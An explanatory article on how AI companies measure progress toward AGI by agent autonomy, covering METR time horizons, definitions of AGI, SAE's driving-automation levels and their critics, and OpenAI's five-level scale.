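# Company roadmaps to AGI that measure progress by how independently AI agents work

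## What does it mean to measure AI progress by autonomy?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, though companies define it differently. Several of the companies developing the most advanced AI systems aim to build AGI or something close to it, and they need a way to tell how near they are. They can use test scores, or they can measure how much a system can do before a person has to step in. On the second measure, a chatbot that answers questions ranks near the bottom, and a system that could run a research project by itself for months would rank near the top.

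Some companies have drawn up stages of AI progress that roughly follow increasing autonomy. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) reports that in 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, showed its staff five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. A company could instead measure how good its systems are at the work, whoever is in charge of it. Whether the choice matters depends on the meaning of a few terms that people tend to use loosely.

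### One request, handled two ways

Suppose the sales manager of a small bicycle maker wants a report on the German market for electric bicycles. With a tool-like system, the manager asks for a list of the main manufacturers and gets one. The manager then realizes the report needs prices, finds a table of them, pastes it in and asks for a summary. The figures stop at 2024, so the manager looks for newer ones, asks for a chart, and assembles the report from the pieces. The system may have written most of the words, but it is tool-like because it answers a question or performs a limited task only when someone asks, and leaves the next step to them.

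An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. Given the same request once, it drafts a plan, searches the web, downloads sales data, and writes and runs code to clean the data. Two sources disagree about last year's sales, so it looks for a third. It then returns a finished report. The manager might have approved the plan and commented on a draft along the way, or might have done nothing after making the request.

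The same model can work with different degrees of autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use the example of a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They keep the model, its tools and its computer the same and vary only the user's role, which gives five levels: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator does the planning, while the system suggests search queries and completes lines of code, much as "copilot" products do. The consultant reviews a plan that the agent has written, answers its questions and asks for changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly. Feng and colleagues use the word "agent" even for the operator's assistant, which many people would call a tool, so the border between the two is blurry.

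When a company announces an agent, it may also be unclear how much work is left for a person. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of the term and compared two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition requires independence from the user. Anthropic's concerns who controls the method, so a system could meet it even if someone watched every step. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions, only one of which is autonomy.

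### Capability and autonomy can come apart

A system's capability is what it can do and how well, regardless of how much freedom it has. Its autonomy is the degree to which it works without human involvement in a given use. The two often increase together, so they are easy to confuse.

A developer can set an AI system's autonomy separately from its capability. If the strongest available model loses its web access and its ability to run code, and can only answer questions, it still reasons and writes as well as before but has almost no autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps its tools but needs the user's approval before every action. They also imagine a highly autonomous program with very little capability, which has only a calculator and runs in the background of an application, doing large volumes of sums without supervision.

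*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, builds the same distinction into its procedure. One scale rates what an agent is technically able to do, from no advanced planning to potentially operating independently for extended periods. A separate scale records how much autonomy an organisation allows. The first rating informs the second but does not determine it, so an organisation could have good reasons to allow a very capable agent little autonomy.

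Autonomy and capability are not completely separate. Few people would leave an agent alone with their accounts if it got half its tasks wrong, so low capability limits how much autonomy anyone would sensibly grant. Some capabilities, such as noticing a mistake and recovering from it, also matter most when nobody is around to help. With a tool-like system, the person watching over it can catch and fix the mistakes.

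If agents in a company run unattended for longer this year than last, the agents may have improved, or their users may have come to trust them more or simply stopped checking. Longer unattended runs alone aren't enough to determine which of these happened. Anyone who measures progress by autonomy has to deal with this problem, and it's probably the main reason to keep the terms "autonomy" and "progress" separate.

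### Task length, running time and interventions

Measures of autonomy often start with task length, the time a skilled person would need to complete a task. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt most of them, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%.

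In its simplest form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is four hours and b happens to be 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a sixteen-hour one.

People regularly misread the horizon as the time an agent can work by itself. In a note by one of the original paper's main authors, METR (2026) clarified that the horizon is the amount of human labour an agent can replace at that success rate, and that successful agents are usually much faster than people. The bicycle report, whose figures are invented, shows how far the two quantities can diverge.

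| | Market report, first agent | Market report, second agent | Hourly price check for five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length (human time) | 8 hours | 8 hours | 1 minute |
| Time the agent runs | 40 minutes | 3 hours | 120 hours |
| Human interventions | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The price checker runs longest and nobody interrupts it, but it is by far the least impressive. Its task length is one minute because it repeats a one-minute task 120 times. METR applies this rule to its own measure. A thousand separate one-hour math problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since many people could split them up and work in parallel. The second report-writing agent is slower than the first but more autonomous.

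Counting interventions can also mislead, because an agent that needs fewer of them may take up more human time. Suppose the manager spent ten minutes on each of the first agent's three interventions, supplying a password, correcting a currency and narrowing the question to private buyers. A later version needs help only once, but the manager takes an hour to find out why its sales total is a fifth too high. Interventions have fallen by two thirds, while human work has doubled. METR says more generally that an agent which needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more labour.

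OpenAI has published figures for all three quantities. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, sorted tasks by the time a person would need. It reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labour, and that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention during the previous six months. The 3.1 figure adds up the hours of many agents running at once and is a poor measure of their output, so it doesn't mean that agents did three times as much research as people. In November OpenAI published a figure that combines task length with intervention. Agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run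 checks*. A combined figure like this is more informative about autonomy than either number alone, though it still comes from the company whose progress it measures.

METR's horizon, by contrast, is closer to a measure of capability. Its agents work alone because the test requires it, and none of the tasks in the suite described in January 2026 involved back-and-forth with a person. METR explains in its note that if an agent someday has a three-year horizon, that won't show whether it could do a three-year job entirely by itself or only with the feedback a manager would normally give.

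The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The estimates also have wide error bars. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure above 16 hours.

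*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The long tasks that agents do well are mostly ones where a computer can check the answer, which a single number of hours doesn't show.

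### AGI with and without autonomy

OpenAI made autonomy part of its goal well before it sold agents. Its April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, this requires both a high degree of autonomy and better-than-human performance. A system that answered every question better than any expert, but needed a person to carry out each step, would not be autonomous enough to qualify. The charter does not specify how autonomous a system must be to count as "highly autonomous".

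OpenAI has not always included autonomy in its definition of AGI. An older, undated page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and a system that only answers questions could meet that definition. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief executive restated the mission in April 2026, does not define AGI.

Many other definitions of AGI leave autonomy out. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) includes this wording in a table of definitions it criticises. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, ranks systems by performance and generality and puts autonomy on a separate scale.

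The most detailed attempt to define AGI, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), describes it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities worth 10% each, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The score includes planning as part of reasoning but not the ability to work unsupervised, and the paper says that the score does not directly predict automation.

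The same system could therefore count as AGI under one definition and not under another, even if everyone agrees about what it can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a system that excels across many cognitive fields and counts as AGI in economic terms, yet lacks the autonomous pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that whoever sets the definition gains power, because they also determine when someone can announce that AGI has arrived, which can affect company valuations and regulation. In 2024, for example, under the terms Goldman describes, OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point.

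### Classification, roadmap and dated goal

Lists of stages also cause confusion because the same list can be used for different purposes. One is classification, which means sorting systems into named groups, as in the levels of driving automation and the scheme from Morris and colleagues. A classification can be vague or unhelpful, but nobody can fall behind on it because it includes no promise that anyone will build the higher levels.

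A roadmap is a company's statement of the stages it intends to reach, with or without dates. It commits the company to a direction, but the company can revise it quietly. A dated goal is easier to check. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026, and it is also working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To judge fairly whether OpenAI has met this goal, we need to consider both the length of the tasks and how much human direction the system needs.

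A list of levels meant to classify progress can also come to serve as a plan. OpenAI's five levels became public as a classification for tracking progress, and Goldman pointed out that the list did not include the term AGI. But executives reportedly also told staff that the company was at the first level and close to the second. Employees who are told which level their company has reached and which comes next could reasonably take the list as a plan.

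If these schemes only describe what companies would have built anyway, the choice of measure is mostly a matter of clear communication. But the choice could change what gets built if companies use the measure to allocate staff and computing power and to plan products. A company that measures independence would then have a reason to work on removing the bicycle manager from the process, while one that measures capability might work on giving the manager better answers. Feng and colleagues suspect that benchmarks already have a similar effect. They suggest, without testing it, that developers likely keep working on automation partly because the usual benchmarks score agents on finishing tasks alone.

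## What did the levels of driving automation do to the car industry?

The best-known levels scheme in engineering is the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, published in 2014. Google DeepMind later used them as a model for its levels of AGI. The car levels have been around for more than ten years, so they offer some evidence of what happens when an industry describes its products by how little a person has to do.

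### From undersea robots to separate functions

Numbered levels of automation are older than driverless cars. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could remotely control underwater vehicles fitted with sensors and mechanical arms. They drew up a ten-level scale for dividing a decision between an operator and a computer.

In the most widely used version of the scale, an operator who needs to take a nut off a bolt on the seabed does the whole job at level 1. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers possible actions, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it in time. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in what it tells the operator afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and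 ignores the operator.

A single number poorly describes how automated even this small job is, because finding the nut, choosing a grip and turning the arm are different functions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided automation into four types, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. For example, the undersea vehicle could search for the nut automatically, leave the operator to decide what to do about it, and then unscrew it unaided.

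Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They judged a design first by its effects on the people using it, then by its reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can require them to coordinate in new ways. Under this approach, the right level of automation for a function may well be low.

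### What the six levels mean

SAE International went back to one number, but it assigns the number to a single feature of a car. The current edition of its J3016 standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), concerns the moment-to-moment task of driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it. The task doesn't include choosing where to go or when to travel.

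A feature's level depends on who does each part of the driving, who takes over if something goes wrong, and whether the feature works only in certain conditions. SAE calls these conditions the operational design domain, which can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and geographical area.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
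| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | A person who is ready to respond | Limited |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

For a level 5 car, "unlimited" means it must cope with any road and weather that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage, so a white-out snowstorm may still stop it.

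A motorway assistant that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead is at level 2, because the driver still has to watch for hazards. A driver who reads messages instead is neglecting that job but is still responsible for it, because SAE assigns roles based on how the system is designed, regardless of what people do in practice.

A level 3, or conditional, system might drive by itself in stop-and-go motorway traffic. The person behind the wheel can stop watching the road but has to take over when the system alerts them, for instance because the traffic has cleared. Even if the system can usually pull over safely by itself, it stays at level 3 as long as it sometimes relies on a person to respond.

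A robotaxi that carries passengers around part of a city is at level 4 if it can bring itself to a safe stop whenever it has a fault or is about to leave its area. It isn't at level 5, because it works only in that area. If the operator occasionally relied on someone in a control room to take over after a failure, the robotaxi would be at level 3, even with nobody in the driver's seat. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4, and new terms for remote support, among the main changes in the 2021 edition.

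A robotaxi prototype with a safety driver counts as level 4 if its developer intends to build a level 4 vehicle. SAE International says that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the feature is supposed to do. A company can therefore correctly describe a car as level 4 even if removing the safety driver would be unwise for years to come.

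### Does a higher level mean a better car?

SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a summary of the first edition of its levels of driving automation, presents the levels as descriptive and as implying no particular order of market introduction. The 2021 edition likewise calls them "nominal, rather than ordinal", which means that the numbers are only names and don't rank systems by merit, technical sophistication or the order in which companies should deploy them.

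One of SAE's examples is the driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed tracks at airports for decades, which are at level 4. A level 3 system that handles mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. The level numbers can mislead because the scheme combines what the system does with where it can do it. SAE acknowledges that it merged the two for simplicity, and says that an accurate description of a feature at levels 1 to 4 needs both the level and the operating conditions.

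The levels are ordered by how little they require of a person, although SAE says the numbers are only names. Each row of SAE's table gives the system more of the job or removes a restriction, and the labels run from "no" through "partial" to "full". SAE itself refers to "a step-wise progression through the levels" when explaining how it adapted an earlier German scheme. Its claim that the levels have no order is sound only as a warning that a higher level isn't necessarily better.

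The German scheme also had no level 5. SAE added it, which gave the list an endpoint that may not be reachable. In 2018 John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, said he wasn't sure the industry would ever reach level 5.

### Regulators, company targets and the handover problem

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, published its own five levels in 2013. In 2016 the Department of Transportation switched to the six levels in SAE's J3016 standard in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, this made J3016 the de facto global standard. It gave lawmakers, engineers and journalists a common vocabulary, but it imposes no requirements, and a car's level is not evidence that the car is safe. Canellas and Haga argue in *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) that NHTSA's use of levels is a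 liability for both the design and the regulation of vehicles.

Carmakers began to use the levels in their targets. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a level 4 car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in a commercial ride service in 2021. It missed that date, and in 2022 it stopped backing Argo AI, the company developing the driving system, and moved its spending towards level 2 and level 3 features. The target was less exact than it sounded, because the level specified only who would do the driving and not which roads and weather the car would have to handle. Those conditions largely determine how hard a level 4 car is to build. Ford would probably have pursued driverless taxis without SAE's vocabulary, since Google was already testing driverless cars.

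Level 3 proved awkward because it allows people to stop paying attention but depends on them to take over at short notice. Someone who has been watching a film has to notice the request to take over, work out what is happening on the road and take control. Engineers in other industries already knew this problem. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator, who still has to handle abnormal conditions, the hardest part of the work, but gets less practice at it.

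Mica Endsley and David Kaber found something similar in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. In a simulated control task, automation helped people most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it was working normally. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. A person and a computer generating options together also did worse than either alone. A laboratory task is very different from driving on a motorway, and Jamieson and Skraaning caution that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The experiment is better evidence that a handover can go wrong than of how often it would in a car.

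In 2013 Google filmed people testing a motorway system that needed them to take over when necessary, and some of them napped, put on makeup or used their phones. Google dropped the approach and concentrated on cars that would never need a driver to step in. Ford also planned to skip level 3. Audi announced a level 3 system for its A8 saloon in 2017 but abandoned it in 2020 without releasing it to customers. Mercedes-Benz released one in Germany in 2022, for heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The driver has about ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. Mercedes has since raised the top speed to 95 km/h, at which the car travels about 260 metres in ten seconds.

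By early 2026, market success didn't rise or fall steadily with the level of automation. Level 2 features are common in new cars. They include Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to keep watching the road despite its name. Safe Self Drive's *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)* (2026) describes level 3 as stalling among consumers while level 4 robotaxis expand across major cities. An unsigned consumer guide is weak evidence about a whole market, but Waymo's growth fits the description. In 2025, the company carried paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

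Level 4 probably overtook level 3 because they are different kinds of product. A robotaxi company chooses its streets, maps them, maintains its own cars and keeps trained staff on call. A carmaker selling a level 3 system has to rely on whoever buys the car. Companies skipped a level when they had a commercial or safety reason to, so the numbering can't have influenced them very strongly.

### The critics and SAE's replies

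In 2012, two years before SAE published its scheme, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* advised the US military to abandon levels of autonomy. A task force of the Defense Science Board, an independent committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, wrote the report after studying how the armed services were developing drones and other unmanned vehicles.

According to the board, military planners had misread Sheridan's levels, which describe how an operator and a machine are interacting at a given moment in a mission. Planners had treated them as development milestones, as if a vehicle worked at one level throughout a mission and each level were a harder version of the last. In practice, a drone might steer itself while a person interprets its pictures, so it would be at several levels at once, and the mix could change between take-off and landing.

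The board thought this mistake caused practical problems. Developers aiming for the next level concentrated on what the machine could do and neglected the interfaces that let operators follow what it was doing. The resulting designs were brittle, and the services had to add staff to compensate, so an effort to make vehicles more independent could end up requiring more people.

The board still saw value in autonomy, and found that the services were making too little use of proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing. It wanted designers to decide how to divide the work between the computer and the person for each function and phase of a mission, which is close to what Parasuraman and colleagues had recommended. The board based its judgement on briefings and existing studies. It didn't compare programmes with and without levels, so the size of the harm is unknown. Even so, its judgement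 is more direct evidence than anything from the car industry that using a levels scheme as a plan can distort development.

SAE's scheme avoids part of the problem because its levels apply to individual features while they are switched on. One car can have level 1 cruise control, a level 2 motorway assistant, a level 3 traffic-jam feature and level 4 parking. But the board's complaint about neglecting the operator still applies, since a buyer can't tell from a level how well the car and its driver work together.

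Other critics object that the levels leave out much about a vehicle's surroundings. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on dedicated tracks at Heathrow Airport have both been called level 4, though they have little else in common. A driverless service can depend on detailed maps, lane markings, data links, the habits of local cyclists, and the work of safety drivers and remote staff. London's Victoria line has run its trains automatically since 1968 with fairly simple technology, because the tunnels keep everyone else out of the way. Changing the road may sometimes be a better investment than building a more capable car. People who think of progress as moving up the levels can easily miss that option and may put money into sensors and computing power instead.

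SAE can reply that it asks people to state the operating conditions along with the level, and that its definitions cover remote assistants and the dispatchers who manage driverless vehicles. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for the standard's tenth anniversary, defends J3016 as a shared terminology that helped the field learn and came to include the human roles in driving automation.

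That is a fair answer for an engineer who reads all 41 pages of the standard, but most people only see the level number. In *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, PAVE, which works on public education about automated vehicles, reports significant confusion and misuse in public discussion of the levels and attributes this to the engineering viewpoint behind them. PAVE proposes a second set of categories for drivers and leaves SAE's to engineers.

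Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* sorts trips by what the person may have to do. On some trips you may need to drive to stay safe, and on others you may need to drive only to reach your destination. Someone who falls asleep in a level 3 car could be in danger, while someone who does so in a level 4 motorway car may wake up safe at the side of the road. This wording tells passengers what they most need to know about the two levels, without suggesting that one is a step towards the other.

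### What carries over to AI

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends the vehicle levels to AI agents in general. A grammar checker that only suggests corrections is at level 1. A surgical robot is at level 3 if it closes a wound by itself but calls the surgeon when there is unexpected bleeding. A warehouse robot inside a fenced site is at level 4. The surgical robot closely matches a level 3 car, including the awkward handover to a human.

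The top level fits less well. Mirsky's example of full autonomy in all conditions is a digital agronomist that runs planting, irrigation and harvesting without human oversight. SAE's rules would put it at level 4, because it works only on farms. "All conditions" has a definite meaning for a car because driving is one task and an ordinary driver is the benchmark. Nobody has a list of everything a general AI system might do, so a level defined as full autonomy has no clear boundary.

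A car can also usually fail safely by pulling over, and the difference between levels 3 and 4 depends on this. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave things worse than if it had finished or never started. Anyone who applies the distinction to AI would have to define a safe failure for each kind of task.

Driving automation also differs from general AI in how much authority people might hand over. Even a level 5 car goes where someone sends it, and SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly because the most advanced driving systems still obey their users' commands. A scale for general AI might extend to systems that choose which problems to work on. Moving up that scale would mean handing over decisions that SAE leaves outside the driving task.

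SAE's advice to report the conditions along with the level applies at least as strongly to AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites J3016 as proof that such scales can anchor regulation and industry practice. The American adoption of the levels supports this, although it doesn't show that the levels made anyone safer. ARC itself combines the five user roles from Feng and colleagues with twelve other ratings, including how many systems an agent can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. A high score on any one of them puts an agent in the top risk tier, even if a person supervises it closely.

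AI companies also assign levels to their own products, as carmakers do. A developer could call an agent an independent researcher because it intends to build one, while its staff still check every result, much as a level 4 prototype carries a safety driver. A claim about an AI system's level is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says whether the level describes the system's design or how it is used now.

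The handover problem carries over to only some uses of AI. A person who hasn't followed an agent's work for three hours is poorly placed to judge its request for approval, just as the level 3 driver is poorly placed to take the wheel. But unlike a car at motorway speed, an agent writing a market report can wait until the person has caught up. The closest parallels are agents doing urgent work, such as defending a computer network during an attack.

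## What are OpenAI's five levels, and how has the company used them?

OpenAI's levels are far less detailed than SAE's. The company's leaders presented them to employees at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported them two days later. NDTV's republished copy of the Bloomberg story, *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving*, attributes most of the facts to an OpenAI spokesperson. OpenAI also planned to show the levels to investors and other outsiders.

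According to the spokesperson, executives told staff that OpenAI was at level 1 and about to reach level 2. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the executives also demonstrated a research project with GPT-4 that OpenAI thought showed signs of human-like reasoning. The spokesperson would only say that the company is always testing new capabilities.

Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels and expected to adjust them after hearing from employees, investors and the board. On 23 July OpenAI posted on X that the levels would help it and its stakeholders "categorize and track AI progress", and that it would share more soon (quoted in Griffin, 2024, *The 5 steps OpenAI thinks will lead to AI building and running companies*). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a fuller version since, and the public definitions total fewer than thirty words.

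### What OpenAI wrote and what reporters wrote

Those words come from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* copied. Bloomberg's article describes some of the levels differently, with extra detail that may well have come from OpenAI, but the article doesn't make clear how much of it did.

| Level | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's description |
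|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can converse with people |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem solving | Solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
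| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | Can do the work of an organization |

The descriptions differ most for agents and innovators. A chatbot that looks up a train time on the web has taken an action, so it arguably meets OpenAI's wording for level 3, but it is nowhere near doing several days of work. A system that checks a chemist's calculations aids invention, but to come up with innovations it would have to supply the idea itself.

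Other outlets then paraphrased Bloomberg. Quartz wrote that innovators, the fourth level, can help develop new inventions, while The Decoder wrote that they can make new inventions. Readers of the two articles could therefore disagree about whether AI has reached level 4.

The wording also affects whether the five levels measure autonomy at all. Axios remarked that they make no reference to AI acting on its own initiative without human direction. That is a strict standard for autonomy, since even an agent that works for days is pursuing a goal somebody gave it. But OpenAI's document doesn't mention unsupervised work either. The main reasons to read the levels as a scale of autonomy are Bloomberg's phrase "several days" and the final level, at which AI does the work of everyone in an organisation.

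### Do the stages have to come in this order?

The five levels measure different kinds of things. The first two, conversation and problem solving, are abilities. "Agents" describes a way of working, "innovators" a kind of result, and "organizations" an amount of work. A system could therefore reach some of the higher levels without reaching the ones below them.

One example appeared within three months of the staff meeting. The video *OpenAI: ‘We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning’* (2024) describes how a mathematics professor gave a problem to o1-mini, a small version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. After 43 seconds it produced a new and correct proof, which the professor considered more elegant than the human one. The model acted like a tool, answering a question and leaving the professor to decide what to do with the proof, yet it had helped with something new. Olivier Toubia, a Columbia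 business professor whom Griffin quotes, had already said that innovators were in some ways here, because ChatGPT could devise an app and write its code "with a bit of guidance".

Agents don't need to be reasoners, either. Human agents book travel and deliver parcels without a doctorate, and a simple program, like the price checker in the bicycle maker example, can take actions for days. An AI system could also do the work of an organisation, the top level, without qualifying as an innovator, because plenty of grocery shops and taxi firms employ nobody with a doctorate and have never invented anything.

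OpenAI could reply that the order of the levels is a forecast about engineering, and that better reasoning happens to be the easiest route to useful agents. A simple example gives this some support. Suppose an agent needs 100 independent steps to finish a task and can't recover from a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing is p^100, which is about 37% when p is 99% and about 90% when p is 99.9%. A modest improvement in reasoning could turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and a model that detects its own errors would do even better.

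This explains why agents might become useful soon after reasoning models, but not why an agent needs doctorate-level reasoning or why innovators would come after agents. The order may still turn out to be roughly right as a forecast for OpenAI's own products. It is much less useful for classifying systems, because a system can fit levels 1, 2 and 4 and miss level 3.

### Deciding when a level has been reached

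OpenAI has not published a test for any of the levels. Level 2, "human-level problem solving," doesn't specify which humans or which problems, and whether a model qualifies depends heavily on both. The video's narrator argued in October 2024 that it had become easier to find a reasoning test that o1 passed and an educated adult failed than the reverse. But the narrator had also built a benchmark on which people still beat the models. On SciCode, a set of 80 scientific programming problems based partly on methods from Nobel Prize-winning research, o1-preview scored 7.7%. Most adults would do badly on SciCode too, so the low score doesn't show whether the model had reached level 2.

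The higher levels are vaguer. The "organisation" level could refer to a bakery with two staff or a company that makes cars in thirty countries. Bloomberg's description of agents does give a figure, "several days", but this could mean how long the agent runs or how long the task is. Axios suspected that companies were "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another".

OpenAI's levels have no tests, so the company decides for itself when it has reached one. Carmakers also assign SAE levels to their own cars, but SAE specifies what a carmaker is claiming, such as who takes over after a failure. An outsider can therefore show that a level 4 claim is false if the car relies on a driver, but could not disprove an OpenAI claim to level 2 in the same way.

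### Do the upper levels describe superintelligence?

Another early objection was that the list passes human-level AI well before its last level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general fields, and he describes several forms it could take. One is a mind like a person's that runs much faster. A doctorate-level reasoner would arguably qualify, since language models already answer faster than any expert. Another is a mind that thinks far better than any person's, as an innovator might have to if it kept finding what human researchers had missed. A level 5 system made up of many agents would resemble a third form, in which many smaller intelligences combine to outperform people.

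For innovators, the objection is stronger against Bloomberg's description than against OpenAI's document, because a good laboratory assistant can aid invention without anyone calling that superintelligence. The superintelligence label is more convincing for organisations. A system that could run a corner shop would replace a few people without outthinking any of them, but one that could do the work of a carmaker would be far more capable than any individual. Some time earlier, it would very probably also have met the charter's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

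The document doesn't say where on the list AGI belongs. Goldman asked whether it would arrive at level 4, level 5 or some unlisted level 6, and where superintelligence came in. The answer mattered commercially because Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before AGI. Goldman thought declaring AGI would benefit OpenAI. The video's narrator saw an incentive to define AGI as far off as possible, and wondered whether this was why the levels reach so high. Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from the licences, but it would also have strained relations with Microsoft, which had invested at least $13 billion according to The Enlightened Spectator's *Artificial General Intelligence*. There is no direct evidence that these incentives shaped the list.

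Griffin's article also includes a harsher reading from Toubia, who said that the stages looked more like a plan to make workers obsolete than a route to AGI, because all of them except reasoning concern business uses more than science. This fairly describes the vocabulary, but five short definitions are not enough to show what OpenAI intended.

### From level 2 to "the AGI era"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the levels most in the months after the staff meeting. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. At a T-Mobile event on 18 September, Altman said o1 was taking OpenAI from level 1 to the beginning of level 2. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* also reports his prediction that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly".

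Less than two weeks later, at OpenAI's DevDay developer conference, Altman was more definite, saying the company had "clearly" reached level 2 with o1. In the answer shown in the video, he said OpenAI was trying to stop talking about AGI in general, and had adopted the levels, because the word had become "so overloaded". He listed all five, added "roughly", and said o1 would feel surprisingly capable once OpenAI made it "very agent-like". In that answer, he did not mention any test that o1 had passed.

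At the same event, Altman described a milestone that isn't one of the five levels. He said an AI system much better at AI research than all of OpenAI would feel like an important break, even if progress was really a smooth curve. This idea has lasted longer in OpenAI's public plans than the levels have.

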